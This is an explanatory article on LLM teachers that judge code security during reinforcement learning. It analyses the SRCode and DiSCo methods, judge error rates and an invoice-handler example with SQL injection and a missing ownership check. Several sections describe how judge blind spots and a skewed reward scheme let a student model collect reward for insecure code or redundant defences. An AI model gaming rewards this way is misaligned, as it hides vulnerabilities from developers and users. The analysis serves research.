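# Teacher models as judges of code security in reinforcement learning, and how their errors limit the student

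## What it means to judge code security during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of language models use it for code partly because they can often score a program easily by running it and checking its output. But a program can do everything its user asked for and still let a stranger read the database, so training a model to write secure code requires a way to judge a program's security.

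The *security judge* decides whether the code a model writes during training is secure. It may be a set of fixed rules, a script that attacks the program, a small model built for the purpose, or a large general-purpose language model. A large model in this role is the *teacher*, and the model in training is the *student* (papers on reinforcement learning also call it the *policy*). The student gets no direct information about whether its code is secure, only a reward based on the judge's verdict. When the verdict is wrong, the student is still rewarded according to it.

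Working code is insecure often enough to make judging security during training worthwhile. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program against both functional and security tests. Of the programs that worked, 29.2% failed the security tests. In BaxBench, another benchmark, models write complete web backends, and the ones that work are then attacked. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that the attacks succeed against around half of them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, cites a benchmark of coding agents in real repositories on which most of the working solutions were insecure, even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability. Benchmarks like these use tasks chosen because they can lead to insecure code, so the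 percentages probably overstate the rate in everyday code.

### The training loop

A round of training starts with a coding prompt. The student writes several programs in response, each called a *rollout*. The judge scores each rollout, and the score becomes its reward. An algorithm then converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each rollout, or each part of it, did than expected. It adjusts the student's parameters slightly to make outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The next round uses the updated student.

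Published systems use quite different judges. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a static analyser, a program that checks code for weaknesses using fixed rules, without running it. Code earns 1 if the analyser detects no weakness and 0 otherwise. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model of 8 billion parameters to score code, and gives 2 points for a "secure" verdict and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SRCode, a system in which a teacher model marks the secure parts of each program and flags vulnerable programs for a penalty.

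A security verdict cannot be the whole reward. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded their model only for code without vulnerabilities, and it learned to produce empty programs and comments. They therefore combine the security score with the share of unit tests the program passes, and give −1 to code that does not run. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Wu and colleagues judged it too expensive to write good tests for all of their 24,000 prompts, so in place of tests they reward the student for staying close, in length and structure, to the code it wrote before training.

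### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms for the update step come up throughout this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a way to take several learning steps on one batch of attempts without damaging the model. In a language model, PPO works on each token, the short chunk of text that the model produces at each step. It divides the token's probability under the updated student by its probability under the student that wrote the rollout, then multiplies that ratio by the token's advantage. Increasing this product makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. These changes can become large enough to damage the model, so PPO clips the ratio, for instance to between 0.8 and 1.2. With those limits, if a token has a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.10, raising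 its probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the product any further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped version −0.39. PPO also trains a second network, the *value model*, alongside the student to predict the reward still to come. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus this prediction.

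The value model is typically about as large as the student, which makes it expensive, and it is hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the last token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops it. The student writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average takes the place of the forecast. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is

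$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, and in the basic version every token of the rollout gets this same number. Suppose the student writes eight programs, the judge passes two of them, and a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fail −0.58. If only one program passes, its advantage rises to +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers got the same verdict, a side effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. And if all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing about security from that prompt. (In that case the formula divides zero by zero, so in practice the denominator includes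 a small constant, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.)

Yao et al. and Quan et al. train their students with PPO, while Wu et al. use GRPO to train the judge itself. Both algorithms take the reward as given and cannot detect a wrong verdict, which matters more here than the choice between them.

### Why security is harder to score than function

A functional test specifies the output a program should return for a given input. A programmer can usually write down a fair sample of what a program should do, but a vulnerability is unwanted behaviour on an input that nobody listed. One working attack proves a program insecure, while proving it secure requires ruling out attacks through any input an outsider could send.

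Someone who has a particular attack in mind can write a test for it, and CWEval and BaxBench depend on such tests. It is harder to write them for thousands of training prompts, or for attacks the test's author did not think of. Yao and colleagues give much the same reasons for not relying on unit tests to find vulnerabilities: the tests cover little and take a lot of work to write for each problem. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) adds that the flaws often occur in valid, functionally correct programs, and lists unsafe data flows, insecure library calls and missing authorization checks among the usual causes. A missing check is hard to detect because there is no faulty line to find.

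A model can also break working code when it fixes a security flaw. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* describes a CWEval task in which the first program works but lets an attacker insert extra header lines into a web server's response. When the model received background material on this weakness, its new program blocked the dangerous characters but also refused any language preference header that listed more than one language, as browsers' headers routinely do. A judge that scored only security would have rated the second program higher despite this bug.

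To say what counts as a weakness, nearly everyone in this field uses the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of numbered types of software and hardware weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Version 5.0, which came out on October 28, 2026, contains 956 weaknesses by the count in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Wu and colleagues define secure code through the catalogue: a program is secure if it contains no known exploit pattern from a defined set of CWE categories. This makes the idea workable, but it also makes "secure" relative to a list, and the lists are short. Wu and colleagues' training prompts span 24 categories, the analyser of Yao and colleagues targets 18, and the dataset behind SRCode covers 14. (The comparison with 956 is a little unfair, since the catalogue includes hardware flaws and describes many weaknesses at several levels of generality.)

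### An invoice handler in three versions

A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. The prompt asks for a Python function in a web application that returns an invoice, given its number, to the user who has signed in. The student might write any of these:

```python
# Version A
def get_invoice(user, number):
    sql = ("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE owner = '" + user.id
           + "' AND number = '" + number + "'")
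    return db.execute(sql).fetchone()

# Version B
def get_invoice(user, number):
    sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?"
    return db.execute(sql, (number,)).fetchone()

# Version C
def get_invoice(user, number):
    sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ? AND owner = ?"
    return db.execute(sql, (number, user.id)).fetchone()
```

Version A builds its database query in SQL by joining strings, so whatever the user types becomes part of the command. Suppose a user called Ana sends `' OR number = '1042` instead of a number. The query's condition becomes `owner = 'ana' AND number = '' OR number = '1042'`. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the last part is enough on its own, and Ana gets invoice 1042 whoever owns it. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the catalogue. MITRE's *CWE-89* gives a similar example, in which a crafted item name bypasses the restriction to the user's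 own items.

Version B uses a parameterised query. The question mark is a placeholder, and the number goes to the database separately as data, so injection fails. Ana can still get invoice 1042 simply by requesting it, because the function never checks that the invoice is hers. In the catalogue, this weakness is CWE-639, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key. MITRE's *CWE-639* also illustrates it with an invoice lookup, in which the developer assumed that people would only request the numbers the interface showed them. Version C has both the placeholder and the ownership condition, so it prevents both problems.

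A programmer would naturally write two tests. In the first, Ana requests her own invoice, 1041, and gets it. In the second, she requests an invoice number that does not exist and gets nothing. Versions A, B and C pass both tests. A test in which Ana requests somebody else's invoice would catch Version B. That test is only a line or two long, but a programmer might not think to write it.

The flaw in Version A is easier to spot than the one in Version B, because joining strings in a query is suspicious in any application. The function in Version B would be fine if it served a public product catalogue. It is vulnerable only because invoices are private, which the judge has to infer from the prompt or the surrounding code. Neither weakness is unusual. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reports that SQL injection came second in MITRE's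 2025 ranking, and MITRE (2025) put CWE-639, the weakness in Version B, in 24th place, up from 30th the year before.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge that sorts programs into secure and vulnerable can go wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is vulnerable code that the judge calls secure. A *false alarm* is secure code that the judge calls vulnerable. The counts below are invented, for a judge that has looked at 200 programs, half of them vulnerable:

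| | Verdict: vulnerable | Verdict: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly vulnerable | 80 | 20 (false passes) | 100 |
| Truly secure | 30 (false alarms) | 70 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of truly vulnerable programs that the judge catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are right, here 80 out of 110, or 73%. A judge can trade one for the other. If it called every program in this set vulnerable, it would have perfect recall but a precision of only 50%. Some real judges also tend to flag too much. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 88% but a precision of 52%, averaged over four sets of labelled code.

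Precision also depends on how much of the code is vulnerable, and that share should fall as the student improves during training. Suppose a better student writes only 20 vulnerable programs in 200. The same judge catches 16 of them and raises 54 false alarms on the other 180, so its precision drops from 73% to 23%. Its recall stays at 80% and its false-alarm rate at 30%, provided the mix of weaknesses and the style of the code do not change.

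Recall doesn't show *which* vulnerabilities the judge misses. Suppose the 100 vulnerable programs in the table are 80 handlers like Version A and 20 like Version B. One judge might miss a fifth of each kind, more or less at random. Another might catch every injection but none of the missing ownership checks. CWE-639 would then be a *blind spot*, a type of vulnerability that the judge consistently misses. Both judges would produce the table above, with the same precision and recall, but the one with the blind spot would fail Version A and give Version B the same reward as Version C.

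## How a teacher's verdict becomes a reward for each token

A teacher model can work offline, before training starts, by writing example programs for the student to learn from, or online, by scoring the programs the student writes during training. Errors are easier to deal with offline, because developers can inspect and correct a fixed set of examples before using it. Online, the teacher gives a new verdict on every rollout, and usually nobody reads the programs or the verdicts.

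### Secure and insecure pairs written in advance

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an offline teacher. The prompts combine 534 known security issues with 75 Python libraries. For each prompt, GPT-4o writes a vulnerable program of 20 to 50 lines, a secure version with as few changes as possible, a short explanation of each, and an instruction that could have led to either program. The dataset, DiSCo, has 9,987 pairs and covers 431 CWE categories. The student first learns to write the explanation and the secure program. Preference training then raises the probability of the secure program relative to the insecure one. Training uses no reward or judge, but the student still depends on GPT-4o's labels for which program is secure.

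That opinion was often wrong. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, found security flaws in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs, either the original flaw or another one. Hasan and colleagues sent the analysers' findings back to GPT-4o for correction, which reduced the figure to 12.7%. After three rounds it fell to 9.4%, but GPT-4o began to over-engineer the code.

They then trained the same student, StarCoder2-7B, on each version of the dataset. The third column below gives the share of its programs with at least one issue on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks. The last column gives its pass rate on HumanEvalX, a test of ordinary coding.

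| Version of DiSCo | "Secure" programs with issues | Student's insecure programs | Student's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One round | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One round, flagged pairs removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three rounds | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

Before any training, 56.3% of the student's programs were insecure. So even the uncorrected data helped a lot, correcting most of the errors helped much more, and removing the remaining flagged pairs made almost no difference. A student can apparently tolerate some wrong labels if most are right. However, CodeQL and Bandit produced the figures in both the second and third columns, so a type of vulnerability that neither analyser detects could be common in the data and in the student's programs without appearing in the table.

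By the same measure, the trained student wrote insecure programs far less often than its teacher. GPT-4o's programs were insecure 53.2% of the time on SecurityEval, even when it was prompted to keep security in mind. The gap is less surprising because GPT-4o had a description of the flaw to fix and feedback from two analysers when it wrote the training pairs, and it has neither when it writes code from scratch.

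### The data behind SRCode

SRCode, Quan and colleagues' system, uses language models both offline and online. The offline part, a pipeline called Vul2Safe, starts from 3,289 samples in PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from real projects. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rewrites the vulnerable functions to make them safe and then reviews its own repairs. The review covers syntax and the one weakness on record for each function, and the model is instructed to ignore any other weaknesses. CodeQL then checks the repairs, and people audit a sample.

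PrimeVul+ is a set of 2,500 tasks of increasing difficulty: detecting a vulnerability, repairing one, and writing a secure function from a description. The student learns detection and repair by imitating reference answers (supervised fine-tuning). It learns to write secure functions by reinforcement learning, with a second model as the online teacher.

### What the teacher returns

The teacher is Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. For each rollout, it receives the task, the student's code and a prompt with four steps: check for missing header files, look for CWE vulnerabilities, list the tokens that belong to secure implementations (such as safe functions, correct headers and defensive checks), and assign a negative reward between some minimum and 0. The prompt forbids explanations in the token list, so an auditor would have no reasoning to check.

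The teacher's prompt also requires it to pay special attention to vulnerabilities that the task describes, and to treat them as the most severe. In the sample task that Quan and colleagues print, the student must write a secure function "for a CWE-918 scenario". Such a hint makes the teacher's work easier than an open-ended security review if the label fits the code, but in this sample it seems not to. CWE-918 is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact a destination of the attacker's choosing. The function only reads the status of a socket that is already open, and the checks specified in the task are for null pointers. A teacher that followed the hint would focus on a weakness that this function can hardly have.

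### From the teacher's answer to an advantage

Let $T$ be the set of tokens the teacher listed as secure, and let $L$ be the length of the program in tokens. The reward for token $t_j$ has three parts:

$$r_j = r^{\text{orig}}_j + \alpha \cdot [\,t_j \in T\,] + \frac{r_{\text{global}}}{L} \cdot [\,\text{the teacher finds a vulnerability}\,]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The term $r^{\text{orig}}_j$ is an ordinary reward from a separate reward model. The constant $\alpha$ is a bonus for each token in $T$. The teacher's negative reward for the program is $r_{\text{global}}$, and the algorithm spreads it evenly over all $L$ tokens.

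Quan and colleagues spread the penalty across tokens because many vulnerabilities consist of something missing from the code, which can't be traced to any single token. When the code does include a defence, the bonus can go to the tokens that implement it.

The rewards then become advantages through a standard method called generalised advantage estimation. Let $V_j$ be the value model's forecast, before token $j$, of the reward still to come. Then

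$$\delta_j = r_j + \gamma V_{j+1} - V_j, \qquad \hat{A}_j = \sum_{l=0}^{L-j-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{j+l}$$

Here $\delta_j$, the surprise at token $j$, is the reward at that token plus the new forecast minus the old one. The advantage $\hat{A}_j$ adds up the surprises from token $j$ to the end of the program. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, both between 0 and 1, make later surprises count less. If both are 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the advantage is the total reward from token $j$ onwards minus the forecast $V_j$. PPO then uses these advantages in its usual clipped update.

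In the invoice handler example, Versions B and C both use a placeholder, but only Version C checks who owns the invoice. SRCode trains on C and C++, but the arithmetic is the same in any language. Below, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $r_{\text{global}} = -0.2$ follow the settings in the SRCode paper, and everything else is invented. Version B has 40 tokens, and the teacher's list matches three of them: the question mark and two tokens that pass the invoice number separately. Version C has five matches, because it contains a second question mark and the teacher also lists the word `owner`. The reward model gives every program 0.50 at the last token.

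| | Version B, flaw caught | Version B, flaw missed | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Bonuses | 3 × 0.20 = +0.60 | 3 × 0.20 = +0.60 | 5 × 0.20 = +1.00 |
| Penalty | 40 × −0.005 = −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +0.90 | +1.10 | +1.50 |
| Advantage of the first token | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.50 |

The last row uses $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and a forecast of 1.00 at the start of the program. If the teacher catches the missing check, Version B scores slightly below the forecast, and PPO makes its opening less likely. If the teacher misses it, Version B keeps the bonuses for the placeholder without the penalty, and PPO makes the same opening more likely. The student then learns to keep writing handlers that prevent injection but let anyone see anyone else's invoice.

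An advantage of rewarding defences directly is that Version C still earns more than Version B in this example, even when the teacher misses the flaw in B. A teacher may fail to detect that an ownership check is missing but still recognise one that is present as good practice. If the teacher overlooks ownership entirely, though, it won't list `owner` either. Version C then has four matches and a total of 1.30, and it leads Version B by 0.20 only because it happens to contain another question mark.

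### Bonuses are larger than penalties

The settings in the paper make the penalty surprisingly small. Quan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and also put a bound of 0.2 on the negative reward. The natural reading is that $r_{\text{global}}$ runs from −0.2 to 0, in line with the range in the teacher's prompt. In that case the worst possible verdict costs a whole program as much as a single listed token earns. (If the bound applied to each token instead, the penalty could be far larger, but nothing in the prompt or the equations suggests this.)

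A correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the secure program gets the higher reward. Suppose the teacher correctly judges two functions, a vulnerable one with six listed tokens and a shorter, secure one with two. The vulnerable function gets 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 from the teacher and the secure one gets 0.4, so if the reward model scores them equally, the vulnerable function ends up with the higher reward.

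With $\lambda$ below 1, the imbalance at an individual token can be even greater. A penalty of 0.2 spread over a program of 400 tokens is 0.0005 per token. If $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, the penalties from any token onward, weighted by powers of $\lambda$, add up to at most 20 times that, or 0.01, while a listed token gets its full bonus of 0.2. The value model will learn to predict some of both, which shrinks the effect of each but doesn't change their relative size.

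It is also unclear which tokens get the bonus, because the teacher returns a list of strings without positions and the equation only tests whether a token is in the set. Taken literally, this rewards every occurrence of a listed string. If the teacher lists `size` because of a proper bounds check, `index >= size`, then the `size` in an unchecked memory copy ten lines later also gets the 0.2 bonus. The student's tokeniser may also split a word like `snprintf` into pieces that match nothing in the list. Quan and colleagues describe no step that deals with either case.

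All this gives the student an incentive to fill its code with recognisable defences, whether or not the code needs them. It is hard to tell whether SRCode's students did this. Their general coding ability didn't suffer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student went from 65.9% to 69.5% on HumanEval Pro, where a model must write a function and then reuse it for a harder problem, and stayed at 64.8% on the similar MBPP Pro. But these scores can't rule out redundant defences, since an unnecessary null check wouldn't make a program fail the tests.

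### How much the student improved

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as the student and three security benchmarks. CWEval counts a program only if it is both functional and secure. CodeLMSec counts the programs in which CodeQL finds no weakness, and CyberSecEval counts the test items for which its own checks detect no vulnerability. All figures are percentages, and higher is better. The numbers in brackets give the CWEval score as a number of tasks.

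| Training | CWEval, C/C++ | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 (15) | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| Supervised only | 32.7 (17) | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| Reinforcement only, no token rewards | 26.9 (14) | 84.5 | 65.8 |
| Reinforcement only, with token rewards | 34.6 (18) | 86.7 | 67.3 |
| Supervised and reinforcement, no token rewards | 30.8 (16) | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| Full method | 38.5 (20) | 88.7 | 74.8 |

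The scores can be converted to task counts because the benchmark is small. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 52 tasks: 20 in C, 21 in C++ and 11 on memory errors in C. Allowing for rounding, nearly all the C/C++ scores in the SRCode paper are multiples of 1/52. These scores probably come from one program per task, although Quan and colleagues mention 64 samples per task for scores of this kind. Averages over 64 samples would seldom equal a whole number of tasks.

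The gain from 28.9 to 38.5 therefore amounts to five more tasks. Even if the trained student kept all 15 tasks the base model solved and added five, the CWEval result for this student is weak evidence on its own. When two equally good models differ on exactly five tasks, all five will favour the same model one time in sixteen. The improvement looks more solid across all the experiments, because all three students that Quan and colleagues tested improved on all three benchmarks. Some improved by a lot, such as DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which went from 57.4% to 86.7% on CodeLMSec.

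Much of the improvement came before the teacher was involved. Supervised training accounts for 10.0 of the 12.8 points that the Qwen student gained on CodeLMSec, and for 6.9 of the 12.9 on CyberSecEval. The CodeLMSec gain also deserves some caution because CodeQL filtered the repairs in the training data and then scored the benchmark. (An earlier table in the paper gives the supervised model 86.0 and 70.3 on these two benchmarks, where the ablation gives 85.9 and 68.8. Quan and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

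Reinforcement learning without the token rewards actually made the supervised model worse on all three benchmarks. With them, it improved on all three.

### What the ablation leaves open

Quan and colleagues attribute this difference to *fine-grained* rewards, which reach the particular tokens that make code secure. They say a single reward for the whole program dilutes the signal for those few tokens among hundreds of unimportant ones. On CWEval, token rewards improve the result by four tasks, both with and without supervised training beforehand.

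But removing the token rewards removes the bonus and the penalty together, and so everything the teacher contributes. Only the reward model remains, and the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text suggests that plain PPO had no explicit security objective, but an appendix describes the same runs as using "instance-level security rewards", meaning a security reward for the whole program. The ablation therefore compares having a security judge with not having one if the main text is right, or a 480-billion-parameter teacher with some other judge if the appendix is right. Either way, it doesn't show that placing the reward on particular tokens made the difference.

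A cleaner experiment would keep the teacher's verdict and add up its bonuses and penalty as usual, but assign the total to the last token. The student would then have the same judge and the same total reward, but the reward would no longer show where the secure code is. Testing the bonuses and the penalty separately would also help, because a wrong "secure" verdict directly affects only the penalty.

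The paper's case study has a similar problem. The task is to read an array index from a string and return −1 if the index is invalid. The student trained by plain PPO checks the index correctly but then prints an error and ends the whole program. SRCode's student makes essentially the same check and returns −1, as required. Ending the program is a real fault, and Quan and colleagues point out that it could let an attacker shut down a service. But both programs contain the bounds check, which is what one would expect the teacher to list. The example shows that SRCode's student followed the task more closely, which could have many causes.

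The DiSCo experiments provide better evidence for fine-grained credit. Hasan and colleagues compared each secure program with its insecure twin, marked the tokens that differed, and applied the preference training only to those, which were on average 26% of the tokens in the secure program and 16% in the insecure one. With this restriction, 11.4% of the student's programs on SecurityEval were insecure. Without it, 32.0% were, no better than the 31.6% from supervised training alone. Both runs used the same pairs and labels. The run without the restriction also lacked a term that protects general coding ability, but that can't explain the gap, since dropping only that term made the code more secure (8.0% insecure) but less functional.

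So it can matter a great deal which tokens receive the training signal. It is less clear that this carries over to SRCode, because SRCode relies on the teacher to name the security-relevant tokens, while DiSCo locates them by mechanically comparing two nearly identical programs. The DiSCo recipe also did poorly in Quan and colleagues' own comparison, where it lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on CWEval's C and C++ tasks from 28.9% to 23.1%, possibly because DiSCo contains only Python.

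### One teacher, without an audit

No one appears to have checked the online teacher's verdicts. The CodeQL analysis and the manual audit covered the repairs that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the dataset. Quan and colleagues don't report a false-pass or false-alarm rate for Qwen3-Coder, and they don't report comparing the token lists with a human reviewer's.

Other researchers have measured how securely Qwen3-Coder writes code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* compares it with the flagship Qwen models before and after it, using CWEval tasks in five languages. Among the 16 weakness types with the highest vulnerability rates, it was clearly the least secure of the three on six. These results are a reason to test this teacher before relying on it, although a model may well detect flaws in someone else's code that it would have produced itself.

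Using different models for the data and the reward is probably a good choice. If DeepSeek-R1 had done both jobs and couldn't recognize a certain type of vulnerability, some of its repairs would contain that vulnerability, and the student would learn them as correct answers. When the student later wrote similar code, DeepSeek-R1 would fail to penalize it, so nothing in the training would correct the mistake. With Qwen3-Coder as the teacher, the vulnerability might be detected and penalized.

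That chance is smaller for flaws that both models overlook. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found that log injection (CWE-117), in which an attacker forges log entries by inserting line breaks, stays near its maximum rate in all seven model families tested, including Qwen and DeepSeek. The two roles may also overlap. Quan and colleagues don't say what data they trained their reward model on, and if they used the Vul2Safe repairs, DeepSeek-R1 influences part of the reward as well.

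Quan and colleagues list this dependence among their limitations, writing that the quality of training is "constrained by the teacher model's security knowledge and reasoning capabilities", and they name reducing it as future work. The constraint is reasonable to expect, but they didn't test it, because they trained all three student models with the same teacher. The gains on CWEval's C and C++ tasks were one task for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, five for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and four for DeepSeek-Coder. These results can't show how much a better teacher would have helped or how much a worse one would have hurt.

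## What language models miss when they judge code security

Quan and colleagues trained their student models on a teacher's verdicts but did not report the teacher's accuracy. Other researchers have measured how well general models judge code security, mostly on functions from real open-source projects. In tests from 2026, most frontier models flagged the majority of vulnerable functions, but they also flagged a large share of secure ones, including functions that developers had already fixed.

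### Vulnerable functions and their patches

The most demanding tests pair a function that has a known vulnerability with the same function after its developers fixed it. The judge sees the two separately and gets the pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. The versions often differ by a single check, as Versions B and C of the invoice handler do, so recognising risky-looking code isn't enough. A student in training will also write some programs with such a check and some without it, and the reward has to differ between them.

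Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran seven well-known models on six sets of pairs. They asked each model for a verdict on each function three times and took the majority. The table shows percentages for the largest set, 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Pair right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Pair backwards | Recall | False-alarm rate |
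|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 78 | 57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 65 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 71 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 84 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 51 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 76 | 73 |

All seven models gave both functions the same verdict in most pairs. A judge that flagged functions at random would get as many pairs backwards as right, so a fairer score is the difference between those two columns, which equals recall minus the false-alarm rate. Grok 4.3 scores highest of the seven, at 22 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is close to guessing, at 3. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models. They could not distinguish the difference from zero for 37 of the 68 models.

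DeepSeek-R1, which wrote and reviewed the repairs in SRCode's training data, flagged 72% of the functions in this test that developers had already patched. Qwen3-Coder, which belongs to the same line of models as SRCode's online teacher, missed about half of the vulnerable functions and flagged nearly half of the patched ones. This test is the closest thing to an audit of the online teacher, and the results aren't reassuring. The teacher may do better in SRCode, though, because it has a description of the task, often with the weakness named, and a student's short programs may be easier to judge than functions from large C projects.

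The F1 score, a common way to report such results, hides the problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a judge that flags everything gets 0.67 on a set that is half vulnerable. GPT-5.2 also scored 0.67 on the pairs above, the highest F1 of the seven models, although it got only 11% of the pairs right. Across all combinations of model and test set, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair (0.86) and only weakly with how often it got the pair right (0.16).

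### A newer model with access to the whole project

A judge might do better if it could look up where a function's inputs come from. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) gave four recent models tools to search the project's source code. One agent reads the function, its callers and the functions it calls, and lists statements that an attacker might exploit. A second agent traces the control and data flow around each candidate and confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain. The system calls the function vulnerable if the second agent confirms at least one candidate.

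With Claude Opus 5.5, the system got 42.0% right on 200 pairs from PrimeVul, the dataset that SRCode's training data also comes from. The best earlier method got 33.8%, but its developers tested it on the full set of 435 pairs. Opus 4.8 got 9% right on Cichoń and Dmitruk's own sample of 200 PrimeVul pairs. The newer model, the search tools and the second agent could each account for part of the improvement, but the two studies don't show how much each contributed.

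The system still raised many false alarms, confirming a vulnerability in 23% to 61% of the patched functions, depending on the model. It also had trouble locating vulnerabilities. In the most precise configuration, again with Opus 5.5, it found 60.5% of the exploitable statements, but only 31.5% of the statements it confirmed were exploitable. SRCode's teacher has a related task, since it must name the tokens that make a program secure.

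Some of these false alarms may be correct, because a patch fixes one known flaw and the function may contain others that nobody has recorded. When Pinzger and colleagues also graded the explanations, using a criterion they describe as lenient, the share of correct pairs rose to 75.5%. Presumably an alarm about something other than the patched flaw counts for less under that criterion. The benchmark can't show whether such an alarm is a mistake or a second vulnerability.

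The labels of older datasets are a more serious problem. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite an analysis that found 20% to 71% of the labels inaccurate, depending on the dataset. PrimeVul's labels are considerably better but still contain errors, so even an ideal judge would not get a full score. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Pinzger and colleagues' sample date from 2021 or 2022, so recent models may have seen the fixes in their training data, which would inflate their scores.

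Frontier models did much better in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which tested them on 150 functions. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 15% to 46%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each flagged 69% of all the functions. The reported scores imply that slightly over half of the functions were vulnerable, so with at most 46% false alarms, these two models must have caught around 90% of the vulnerable ones. That 44-point gap between recall and false alarms is twice the best result in the table above. The paper nevertheless presents the results as a reason to build specialised security models, and one such model did best in its test, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. The differences between these studies suggest that a single accuracy figure for a model would be misleading, because a judge that can tell most vulnerable functions from most secure ones may still overlook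 a missing check.

### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four test sets

The comparison by Wu and colleagues is older, but it covers more languages and is the only one here designed to choose a judge for reinforcement learning. They told each general model which CWE category to look for, so it only had to confirm or rule out one kind of weakness. Besides PrimeVul, they used three sets of labelled code. SVEN covers seven languages, R2Vul covers four languages and 256 weakness types, and ProSec contains synthetic programs, which are perhaps closest to what a student writes.

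| Test set | Programs | Vulnerable | GPT-4.1: precision | recall | false alarms | Gemini 2.5 Flash: precision | recall | false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 870 | 435 | 54.5% | 66.4% | 55% | 51.8% | 84.4% | 79% |
| SVEN | 2,222 | 1,111 | 62.1% | 82.7% | 50% | 52.5% | 89.7% | 81% |
| ProSec | 6,668 | 3,334 | 58.6% | 86.6% | 61% | 50.4% | 95.2% | 94% |
| R2Vul | 1,838 | 906 | 61.6% | 68.0% | 41% | 51.8% | 84.1% | 76% |

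Wu and colleagues report the size of each set and each model's precision and recall. The number of vulnerable programs in a set can be worked out from the recall figures, because recall is the whole number of vulnerable programs a model detects divided by that total. For R2Vul, a total of 906 fits the figures of all eight models compared, and the totals for the other sets fit equally well. The false-alarm rate can then be calculated from precision, recall, the set's size and its number of vulnerable programs.

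PrimeVul's 870 functions are the 435 pairs in its paired test set. SVEN and ProSec are also exactly half vulnerable, as expected of data made from vulnerable programs and their fixes. Slightly under half of R2Vul's programs are vulnerable, so at least some of its secure programs have no vulnerable partner in the test.

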